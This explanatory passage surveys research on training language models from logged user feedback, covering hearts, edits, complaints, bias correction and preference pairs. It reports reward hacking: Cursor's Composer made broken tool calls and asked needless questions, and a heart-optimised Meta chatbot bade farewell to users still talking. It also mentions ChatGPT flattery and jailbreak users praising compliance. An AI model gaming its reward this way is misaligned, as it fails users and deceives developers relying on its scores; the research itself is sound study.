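But both of Composer's hacks happened in live training, and neither required fooling a user. When Composer made a broken tool call, the user's task was left undone, but Cursor had discarded the evidence. Its needless questions may well have annoyed people, but the reward did not penalise them enough, a problem Cursor says its monitoring revealed. Cursor also still relies on benchmarks to catch bad updates before users see them.

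Cursor's argument holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want". Feedback that arrives within an hour can reflect only what users notice in that time. They may keep code with a security hole for months, and it will still count as an edit that persisted. User feedback is probably harder to game than a benchmark when it comes to whether a program runs, but not when it comes to faults users can't see.

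### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

In Cursor's examples, the faults were in how the company scored users' behaviour, but users' own approval can also be a poor target. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to receive more Love reactions, the heart emoji users can add by pressing and holding a message. The researchers call these reactions implicit feedback, although users give them on purpose.

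Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, but Meta AI had enough users for this to be sufficient. Hearts are also easy to interpret as positive, and they were associated with people returning to the chatbot. The researchers adjusted for how much people used it on their first day and checked who was still active between days 8 and 14. A first-day rate of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. However, people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and return to it, so training it to earn more hearts might not make more people return.

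The researchers then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability that a message would receive a heart. They trained it on a million messages, with the share that had hearts raised to 10%. Every message without a heart received the label 0, although many satisfied users never react. These labels can still teach the model which kinds of message attract hearts. On new data, when one message had received a heart and another had not, P[Love] gave the first a higher score about 85% of the time.

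Since each heart applies to a single answer, the researchers also tested whether a reward model could learn to compare answers from unpaired labels. They kept one random answer from each pair in a public preference dataset and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3% less accurate at choosing the better answer than one trained on full pairs.

P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, which users seldom reward with a heart. Removing some of the misleading examples helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues used a separate safety reward to counter the bias against refusals.

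They next tested whether P[Love] could predict how users would react to a new model. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they calculated the average P[Love] score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts when users tried that version. The correlation was 0.95, so the researchers recommend checking the score before releasing a model, alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions to raise P[Love], and a score that predicts well can become less reliable once developers optimise a model for it.

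To test the effect of this optimisation, the researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 70B with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, varying only the weight on hearts. In each round, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training moved it towards the one with the highest reward. A KL penalty limited how far it could move from the original model. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

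| Result | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions from live users | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is an extra 280 hearts per million messages. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats messages as independent even though one person may send many.

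The training mainly changed the chatbot's tone, making it more cheerful and more likely to use exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the 28% gain in hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, although Han and colleagues describe that gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety.

It also learned to say goodbye too often. Users tend to send hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model therefore scored goodbyes highly, even though they don't make a conversation pleasant. When one user kept typing gibberish, the aggressive version answered each message with a farewell. Both versions with a Love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers found no visible reward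 hacking in the moderate version, although its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled.

Real users can't be relied on to expose a hack. A researcher who looked only at hearts would have chosen the aggressive version, which said goodbye to people who were still talking. OpenAI had a related problem in 2025, when a reward based on thumbs-up ratings contributed to flattery in ChatGPT. Han and colleagues limited the hacking by reducing the weight on hearts. They suggest it would be better to count hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

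### Learning from what users change

Edits contain more information than clicks or hearts. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) examines three ways to use them: treating the edited text as the better response in a preference pair, training the model to imitate it, or treating the amount of editing as a penalty and using reinforcement learning to reduce it. The paper tested these methods on simulated users.

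Coactive learning, the theory that Tucker and colleagues apply to edits, assumes that each user has some private standard of quality $R^*$, which the model never observes. The user edits a draft $y$ into $\bar{y}$, and $y^*$ is the best possible answer. The edit is informative if it closes at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the draft and the best answer:

$$R^*(x,\bar{y}) - R^*(x,y) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[R^*(x,y^*) - R^*(x,y)\big] - \xi$$

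If a draft email is worth 2, the edited version 6 and the best possible email 10, the edit closes half the gap, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The term $\xi$ allows for edits that help less than this or make the text worse.

The theory shows why such partial corrections can be enough. Suppose the model always presents the answer that it scores highest. If the user then improves it, the model must have scored a worse text at least as high as a better one. Every real improvement therefore exposes a ranking mistake, and the size of the mistake is the size of the improvement. Over $T$ drafts, this gives a limit on regret, the average gap between the model's drafts and the best possible answers:

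$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\Big(\text{total ranking mistakes} + \sum_t \xi_t\Big)$$

If the edits are reliable and the model makes fewer and fewer ranking mistakes, its drafts must approach the best possible answers, even though no user supplies one. Weak edits slow this down. If they close only a tenth of the gap between a draft and the best answer, the average gap can be up to ten times the average ranking mistake. The result does not guarantee that a language model will learn to rank texts correctly. Researchers have proved such a guarantee for simple linear models but have no comparable proof for large neural networks.

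Tucker and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called CoRLL. The model writes one or more candidate answers and shows the user the one with the highest implicit reward. The algorithm periodically takes a DPO step on a batch of typically 64 pairs, each a draft and its edited version.

Real editors would have cost too much, so the researchers simulated them with a second, expert model already trained for the task. In one version, the expert wrote several alternatives, and the simulated editor returned the one that beat the draft by the smallest margin. In another, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens. CoRLL improved in both cases, and on a summarisation task it learned even when the expert rewrote only the last five tokens.

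The researchers also compared CoRLL with training on preference pairs in which the model had written both answers. They asked GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model:

| Task | Trained on small improvements | Trained on choices between its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Preferred 67% of the time | Preferred 56% of the time |
| Helpful assistant | Preferred 59% of the time | Preferred 54% of the time |

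The edits had an advantage here because they came from a stronger model and could introduce wording the learner would rarely have produced. Edits by a skilled employee might have the same advantage, but hurried edits might not.

In a smaller experiment with film reviews, CoRLL also continued to improve when the edited text was worse than the draft in about 40% of pairs. However, the simulated user usually picked the least bad of the worse texts, so most errors were probably small. Real users may make larger mistakes, and many may make the same one. If most people delete a warning because it looks untidy, collecting more edits will only make the model more likely to leave warnings out.

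In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a model on programmers' edits, using logs from a code completion tool with more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud. They recorded the code before and after the cursor at each request, then tracked what the programmer put between those two fixed points. When the programmer moved to another file or changed the surrounding code, the system treated the code between the two points as the correct answer.

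That text was often much longer than a useful suggestion, so a language model cut it down to something a programmer could check in seconds. Another check removed invalid code and passwords. The researchers then trained the completion model to imitate the remaining text. This requires no rewards or preference pairs, but it assumes that the programmer's final code is a good answer, whereas coactive learning assumes only that it is better than the draft.

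Like Tab, the model had to learn when to suggest nothing. Its training data included one example with an empty correct output for every ten with code. A higher share of empty examples made the model suggest too little.

Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise this rate by making fewer suggestions, as the Tab results show. But the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so fewer suggestions probably don't explain the whole gain. The acceptance rate also rose among users outside Tencent, from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model had learned more than the habits of the company's own programmers. The team improved several parts of its data pipeline during those months, so it is hard to say how much each improvement contributed.

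Dong and colleagues warn that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise. Someone with a deadline might replace a faulty date parser with a hard-coded date, intending to fix it the following week. The system would record that date as the right answer and train the model to suggest it.

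## Why labels from logs are biased, and how training can correct for it

Logged feedback may not be a fair sample of correct judgements about the model being trained, although developers who train on it treat it as one. Users who comment may have had worse experiences than those who stay silent. Users may also comment so late that nobody can tell which answer they mean, or they may be wrong about the answer. The answer may also have come from an older model with faults that the current model doesn't share. Collecting more feedback reduces random error but doesn't fix any of these problems.

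### Users who stay silent

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are good. Users comment on 5% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones, because a failure gives them a reason to write. The log then contains 40 positive and 80 negative labels, so only 33% of the labels are positive even though 80% of the answers are good. This selection bias arises because an answer's chance of receiving a label depends on its quality.

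A developer who knows the two response rates can undo the bias by dividing by them:

$$\frac{40}{0.05} = 800 \text{ good answers}, \qquad \frac{80}{0.40} = 200 \text{ bad answers}$$

Each positive label stands for 20 good answers, and each negative label for 2.5 bad ones, so in training the developer would give positive examples a weight of 20 and negative examples a weight of 2.5. Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that an answer receives a label.

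Developers rarely know the response rates, and they can't work them out from the log. It shows only that 4% of all answers drew praise and 8% drew complaints. As Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out, that gives two equations with three unknowns. Every row of this table would produce the same log:

| Share of answers that are good | Users who comment on a good answer | Users who comment on a bad answer |
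|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 33% | 12% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% |

One way to correct this bias is to have people rate a random sample of answers, including those that no user commented on. Morandi and Viswanathan tested a cheaper option, making a rough assumption about the response rates. They used about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had already scored, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to react to a bad answer as to a good one. The true share of good answers was 62%, but the estimate from the raw feedback was 26%. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised the estimate only to 38%, because satisfied and dissatisfied users also respond at different rates within a topic. Morandi and Viswanathan then assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, which gave an estimate of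 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

The test was favourable because the simulated satisfied users also responded about 7% of the time on average. For a new product, the researchers suggest setting the assumed rates as if half the answers were good. In the example above, this gives rates of 8% and 16%, which produce an estimate of 50%, the same share that was assumed at the start.

Response rates also vary with the kind of answer. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* notes that people often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. A reward model that counts every uncopied answer as bad may therefore learn to undervalue conversation. The paper's ImplicitRM method estimates both the probability that a user likes an answer and the probability that the user acts on that opinion. It then treats each uncopied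 answer as partly liked and partly disliked. On one safety dataset with simulated clicks, the reward model explained 79% of the variation in true preferences with this method, up from 55%. However, the proof that the method removes the bias assumes that its probability estimates are correct. They may be wrong in a real log, because an answer that few people like can look the same as one that many like but few copy.

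### When and why users comment

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every follow-up message in 74 conversations from LMSYS-chat-1M and 34 from WildChat to study when feedback appears. In LMSYS, 43 of the 74 second messages contained feedback, compared with 24 of the 25 that came fifth or later. In WildChat, feedback was common throughout, appearing in 30 of 34 second messages and 85 of 86 from the fifth onwards.

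These rates are probably too high to apply to a whole log. The LMSYS conversations were ones in which earlier annotators had found feedback, and *WildReward*'s judge classed most WildChat follow-ups as neutral. But the trend in LMSYS makes sense, because people tend to leave without comment once their problem is solved, whereas a user who struggles through ten rounds may add nine complaints to the log.

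Late feedback is also harder to attribute. The researchers assumed that each complaint was about the latest answer, but they acknowledge that users sometimes return to an earlier one. If the user in the date-parser example notices only after receiving the tests that the parser mishandles leap years, the complaint will count against the tests.

To find out why people comment, the researchers compared three groups of conversation turns from each dataset: 1,000 that drew praise, 1,000 that drew complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the assistant's answers in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, with little difference between the groups. Most complaints therefore seem to be about poor answers, not refusals.

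Praise was more worrying because, in both datasets, the prompts that led to it were slightly more toxic than random ones, and users tended to praise a model for answering requests it could have refused. Many of the praised LMSYS prompts were jailbreaking attempts, in which users try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and these users praised the model to encourage it. Training on every praised answer would reinforce the model's compliance with such requests.

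### Users who are wrong

Users can also approve of a failure because they have no way to see it. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated small assistants that trained every night on the day's apparent successes, which a separate model chose from users' reactions. On a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the database that the assistant was supposed to update. The separate model interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. A better judge of reactions would not have helped, because the customers didn't know that the attempts had failed.

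In Kongsilp's shopping tests, the users knew the outcome, but some were polite about failures. One version of the judge mistook polite resignation for approval, and performance collapsed in three of five runs. Across 97 runs, the assistant's final performance tended to be worse when a larger share of the training examples were failures (a rank correlation of −0.81). The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so larger ones may cope better. KTO tolerates some mislabelled data, but mistakes that most users share do more harm than random ones.

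Asking for an explicit rating does not necessarily help. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) found in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* that eBay users' five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to produce significant improvements in training, but implicit feedback from a search task did improve the translations. Shoppers may be poor judges of a translation even when their behaviour shows whether it helped them find a product. Developers can try to filter out mistaken feedback, as the Qwen Team does with its fairness label, and some may also have to deal with users who deliberately give false feedback.

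### Learning from another model's answers

Suppose an older model solved date-parsing tasks with a hand-written pattern 90% of the time and with a standard library 10% of the time. The patterns worked in 30% of cases and the library in 80%, so the average success rate in the log is 35%. A new model that uses the library 90% of the time and patterns 10% of the time should succeed in 75% of cases, but this can't be worked out from the log's average alone.

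Importance weighting corrects the average by giving more weight to answers that the new model would write more often. If $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote the logged answers, and $r_i$ is the reward for answer $y_i$ to prompt $x_i$, the estimated value of the new policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

In 100 logged answers, 27 of the 90 pattern answers work, and each has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Eight of the ten library answers work, and each has a weight of nine. The weighted total is 3 + 72 = 75, and dividing by the 100 answers gives the correct 75%.

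But the estimate now depends almost entirely on ten answers. If six had worked instead of eight, the estimate would have been 57%, and if all ten had worked, 93%. The variance is much higher for whole texts, because the weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. For a 200-token answer, the weight is about 17,000 if the new model makes each token 5% more probable and about 0.00004 if it makes each token 5% less probable, so a few answers can outweigh the rest of the log.

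Developers can cap the weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some bias. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the ordinary average with one less sensitive to extreme values. Neither approach can evaluate answers that the old model never gave. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that this is a serious limitation when there are many possible answers. A language model can write an enormous number of them.

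Importance weighting is more practical when the assistant has only a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used it to compare rules for choosing a coaching assistant's tool and style. The study capped the weights at 50, and the cap took effect in at most 0.29% of cases. It also weighted satisfaction ratings by the estimated chance that a user would leave one. This estimate can account for differences that appear in the log, but not for the unrecorded opinions of people who left no rating.

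Developers can't calculate the weights from public chat logs, because the logs omit the probabilities $\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)$. Outsiders can't recompute these probabilities for GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, because OpenAI has not released those models' parameters. They could for an open model such as Vicuna, but only if they knew the exact prompt format and sampling settings. A company that runs its own assistant can avoid the problem by storing the probabilities when the model generates each answer.

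### An early experiment with database queries

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) showed that a neural model could learn from logged human feedback without this correction. Their model turned questions such as "How many hotels are there in Paris?" into queries for OpenStreetMap, a public map database. After training on 2,000 correct examples, it scored 57.45 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

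The researchers ran the model on 1,000 new questions and kept the 995 valid queries it produced. Few people can read the query language, so a program turned each query into simple statements, for example that the town was Paris. Nine recruited users marked each statement right or wrong, which took an average of 16.4 seconds per query. They judged 531 queries entirely correct.

The model had always output its most probable query, so the logging probability of every query was 1. Inverse propensity weighting could therefore correct nothing, as the log contained no alternatives. Simply training on the rewards was also risky, because the model might fit the old model's choices whether or not they were good. The researchers instead divided the reward by the total probability of the logged queries:

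$$\frac{\sum_i r_i\, \pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\sum_i \pi(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

This is an average reward in which more probable queries count for more. Making every logged query more probable by the same factor leaves it unchanged, so training can raise it only by making the better queries more probable relative to the worse ones. Recalculating the average's denominator after every small batch would have been too slow, so the researchers did it four times per pass through the data.

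They also traced each statement back to the tokens that produced it, so the model could learn from the correct parts of a faulty query.

| Training method | F1, human feedback on 995 queries | F1, simulated feedback on 22,765 questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating only the fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| One reward per query | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| One reward per query, reweighted | 58.01 | 62.91 |
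| One reward per token, reweighted | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, the best method improved on the original model by about one point, a small but statistically significant gain. Most of the corrections were to map labels. For example, the model learned to search for a florist under "shop: florist" instead of "landuse: retail". Reweighting alone did not improve results with human feedback. Even in the larger simulation, the best method was only 1.2 points better than imitating the correct queries.

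The experiment also avoided most of the problems of ordinary logs. The nine users rated every query, so there was no selection bias, and the form listed exactly what to check.

### Whether the content of a complaint helps

Liu, Zhang and Choi used ordinary chat logs to test whether a model learns more from what users say in a complaint than from the fact that they complained. They used GPT-4o-mini to find complaints and write new answers to the prompts whose original answers had drawn them. In one version they gave it only the prompt, and in the other they added the original answer and the complaint. They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers. For comparison, they trained on new answers to random prompts, and they used KTO to train directly on the logged answers with their positive or negative labels.

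GPT-4 graded the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by people for the purpose. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users, of which the researchers used 500. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
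| Logged answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaints improved both models on MT-Bench and made both worse on WildBench. The results with LMSYS data were similar, except that Mistral's MT-Bench score did not improve (5.86 with the complaint and 5.87 without).

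Knowing only which prompts had drawn complaints helped little. On MT-Bench, new answers to those prompts were better training data than new answers to random prompts for Vicuna, but worse for Mistral. The paper reports that the complaint prompts did better in three of four comparisons, but its table shows two. On WildBench, random prompts did slightly better in all four comparisons, though only one difference was statistically significant.

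The researchers suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes. Suppose a user asks for a date parser and then complains that it ignores time zones. The new training example presents a parser that handles time zones as the right answer to the original request, which never mentioned them. Such guesses may improve answers to short, vague questions, but WildBench requests average about 500 tokens and usually state what the user wants.

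### What "noisy" means in these results

Some of the noise in what the paper's title calls a "noisy" learning signal came from the judge model. In the fully labelled conversations, the researchers agreed with only 30% of GPT-4o-mini's complaint labels. They found feedback of some kind in 61% of the messages it flagged as containing any. Many of the 20,000 supposed complaints in each training set were therefore probably not complaints. Real complaints are also noisy when they express one person's taste or a new requirement.

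The evaluation may also have understated the benefit. Before training, the researchers used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer. On LMSYS, it scored the answer written with the complaint higher only 19% of the time when it was given just the original prompt, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint. On WildChat, the figures were 9% and 44%.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper partly in reply. In their tests with planted errors, feedback that explained the correction raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for a large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small one. Yet a judge that had not seen the feedback preferred the large model's unaided revisions in 37.8% of comparisons and its revisions with feedback in 27.2%, with the rest tied. In a smaller test that varied how much the feedback revealed, the small model fixed 49% of errors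 unaided, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. The content of accurate feedback is therefore useful for revising an answer.

This is a good explanation for the 19% and 9% figures, but a weaker one for the 48% and 44%, because the reward model's input included the complaint in those comparisons. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also trained no models, so their results do not show whether the losses on WildBench were real.

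Several of the conclusions in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* depend on which models it used. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models that wrote the logged answers, such as Vicuna-13B, which produced over half of the LMSYS conversations. It could fix many of their faults without reading the complaint. A weaker reviser would probably have needed the complaint more, as the small model did in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests. Training Mistral to imitate GPT-4o-mini on random prompts also raised its WildBench score by 75 points, without any user feedback. A company whose model is among the strongest has no better model to imitate, so complaints might help it more than this experiment suggests.

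The mixed results for KTO are also little evidence of how well it works with accurate labels on a model's own answers, because Vicuna and Mistral were trained mostly on other models' answers, with labels from an unreliable judge.

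## Turning complaints into better answers and preference pairs

A complaint often describes the answer the user wanted. Developers can have a language model write that answer, then train on it alone or pair it with the original answer for DPO, which needs two responses. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reports mixed results from training on the rewrites alone, but other researchers have reported larger gains with different versions of the method.

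### From a complaint to a training example

Imagine that a user asks an assistant to compare three Python libraries for reading dates. The assistant writes five paragraphs, and the user replies, "I can't compare anything in this wall of text. Put it in a table." Developers can turn this exchange into training data in four steps:

1. A judge model finds the complaint and links it to the five paragraphs.
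2. A model restates the complaint as an instruction, such as "Present the comparison as a table."
3. A model rewrites the paragraphs to follow the instruction.
4. The developers attach the rewrite to the original request and leave out the complaint.

The last step teaches the model to write the table before anyone complains. It also gives the table and the paragraphs the same prompt, as DPO requires. The table the assistant actually wrote next in the log has a different prompt and may begin with an apology. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper from Meta, instructs its rewriting model not to mention the feedback, and not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that.

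Developers can then use supervised fine-tuning on the table alone or DPO on the pair. DPO worked better in Meta's tests. A third option, self-distillation, uses the complaint to reassess the original answer, so it doesn't need a rewritten one.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied these steps to 148,715 WildChat conversations. GPT-4 checked each user message for 18 signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and found at least one sign in about 12.8% of the conversations. It then summarised what the dissatisfied users wanted and wrote new answers using the summaries as standing instructions. Pairing the new answers with the ones users had complained about gave 20,281 preference pairs.

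The researchers also made an on-policy version, in which the model to be trained wrote both answers, one with the summary and one without. Small models often failed to follow the summary. GPT-4 judged that only about half of their preferred answers matched what the user wanted, compared with over 70% of its own, so the researchers discarded the pairs that failed this check.

### Which answer to keep from the log

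Rewrites made once, before training, don't improve as the model does. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead samples new preferred answers in every round of training. It uses WildFeedback's labels and always keeps the answer that drew the complaint as the rejected one. In the example, the current model writes a table after being given the request, the paragraphs, the complaint and an instruction to improve. In the next round, the updated model writes another table, and *DRIFT* pairs it with the same paragraphs.

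They compared DRIFT with two earlier methods. SPIN takes its preferred answers from the log, using ones that satisfied users, and has the current model write the rejected ones. Iterative DPO has the current model write both. All three started with a warm-up on 491 cases in which the assistant's revision had satisfied a dissatisfied user. These are the scores on WildBench after two rounds with about 4,000 examples:

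| Method | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | n/a | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | From the log | From the current model | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | From the current model, shown the complaint | From the current model, not shown the complaint | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | From the current model, shown the complaint | From the log | 51.1 | 57.6 |

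DRIFT reached 51.7 and 58.3 with all of the complaints, about 11,000. The 7B model peaked at 52.5 in the fourth of five rounds and fell to 51.2 in the fifth.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that SPIN's fixed preferred answers weaken the learning signal. For one pair, DPO changes the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-s)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad s = \beta\rho_w - \beta\rho_l$$

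The researchers call the bracket $d_\theta$. The weight $\sigma(-s)$ shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly.

Suppose the log contains two good tables, A and B, for the same request. SPIN trains the model to write them until it produces each about half the time. But the model's own answers are also the rejected ones, so "A over B" is now as common as "B over A", and the two updates point in opposite directions. If A and B have the same log-ratio, the updates cancel exactly. If A's log-ratio is higher by 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weights are 0.475 and 0.525, and only about a tenth of either update remains. In general, the average update is limited by how much the log-ratios of the fixed answers vary:

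$$\big\|\mathbb{E}[\beta\,\sigma(-s)\,d_\theta]\big\| \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{4}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|d_\theta\|^2}$$

DRIFT avoids this cancellation because the rejected paragraphs came from another model, and the current model's new answers are unlikely to converge on them. The proof that DRIFT's signal lasts assumes that a reasonable share of pairs keep a substantial weight. If training makes the paragraphs so improbable that $s$ reaches 4, the weight falls to 0.018. DRIFT also doesn't check that the new answer is better, so if the model writes another wall of text, training on the pair makes it prefer one wall of text to another.

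The cancellation also can't fully explain SPIN's results. A weak signal would make a model stop improving, but SPIN left both models about 11 points worse than before training. A likelier cause is that SPIN's preferred answers came from ChatGPT and may have trained the models to imitate weaker answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older ChatGPT model, scores only 30.0 on WildBench.

### Whether the complaint or the rewriting model supplies the improvement

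When GPT-4 writes the better answers, a smaller model may improve by imitating GPT-4, regardless of the user's feedback. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that this happened. They trained Phi 3, a small Microsoft model, on the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares its answers with a reference model's. Its win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 24.3% to 34.9%. When they trained it instead on UltraFeedback prompts, for which GPT-4 wrote two answers and chose the better one without user feedback, its win rate reached 32.5%.

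The on-policy versions, where GPT-4 wrote none of the answers, are a better test. The WildFeedback version did better than the UltraFeedback version for all three models on all three benchmarks, if we use length-adjusted win rates for AlpacaEval 2. Some of the differences were tiny, though. WildFeedback also used different prompts, taken from real users, which may have helped regardless of the complaints.

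Meta's experiment separates these effects more clearly. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), starts with WildChat messages in which users try again and give feedback, such as "i said 2000 + word". GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages this way. The researchers kept the 1,268 English-speaking users who had at least three conversations and gave useful feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, they used Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite the assistant's side of the conversations. Some complaints may therefore not fit the new answers.

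The same Llama model then used the complaints to revise the answers, and the researchers trained it on the resulting pairs. No stronger model wrote any of the training text. As a baseline, they had Llama write new answers without seeing the complaint or the old answer. They tested the models on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model played the user and chose between each new answer and ChatGPT's original. They also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests.

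| Training data | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| New answers written without the complaint | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewrites that used the complaint | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2% |

On the first test, new answers written without the complaint produced 13.8 points of the 19.5-point gain. On the two standard benchmarks, the complaint added only 0.5 and 1.2 points.

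Much of the gain probably came from filtering the data with a separate reward model. The researchers used it to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original, along with pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. They report that training on the guided rewrites improved results on the user test by 23.4 points with this filtering and 2.5 points without it.

They also tried RLHI on mathematics. Simulated users pointed out the first wrong step in each of 10,000 faulty solutions, without correcting it. Training on solutions rewritten with this feedback raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The paper gives no result for training on new solutions written without the feedback.

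DRIFT depends even less on what users said. When Wang, Li and colleagues generated the preferred answers without the complaint or the instruction to improve, the 7B model's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 51.0. DRIFT also worked about as well on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than users had identified the poor answers, with the 7B model scoring 50.3 and the 14B model 59.3. The gains may therefore come mostly from contrasting the model's own answers with worse ones from other models. The researchers don't report a test that uses random answers from the log as the rejected ones, which would show whether the complaints matter at all.

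### When one user's wish doesn't suit everyone

Someone else who asks for the same comparison may not want a table. Developers can have a model filter out such personal wishes, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues did in their 2026 paper. In a sample of that model's decisions, a human annotator agreed with 86.1%.

Shi and colleagues wanted to learn what most users prefer. To build their test set, they sorted requests into 70 groups and chose the ten in each group with the most typical stated preferences. After further cleaning, 540 requests remained. Testing on typical preferences suits their aim, but it can't show whether training made answers worse for people with unusual preferences.

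RLHI links each preference to the user who expressed it. A model summarises the user's past messages as a persona, a list of up to five preferences. In training, the persona $p$ becomes part of the prompt, so every $\pi(y \mid x)$ in the DPO loss becomes $\pi(y \mid x, p)$. The model can then learn to write tables for people who like tables, without writing them for everyone. This seems necessary for some preferences. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, about 50% preferred detailed answers and 36% concise ones.

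The trained model seems to use these personas. Adding one to the prompt raised its win rate for personalisation by 7.9 points, compared with 2.1 for the model trained without complaints and 1.6 for the untrained model. Adding a persona also lowered the trained model's win rate for following instructions by one point. A persona can be too general, since someone who wants a table when comparing software may not want one in a condolence letter.

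Personas also let RLHI learn from requests that users didn't complain about. The model generates 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them given the persona. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 77.9%, but the same procedure without personas reached 77.0%. The difference was larger on the user test, where personal preferences count (51.3% with personas, 47.9% without).

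The researchers also found that training on data from the 1,268 users produced a better model than training on a similar amount of data from only ten.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system meant to decide which complaints to trust. UNO turns each complaint into rules. For example, if a user finds a news report about a scientific paper too technical, one rule is to use an accessible style. The model revises its answer to follow the rules, and UNO groups the resulting pairs by request and rule.

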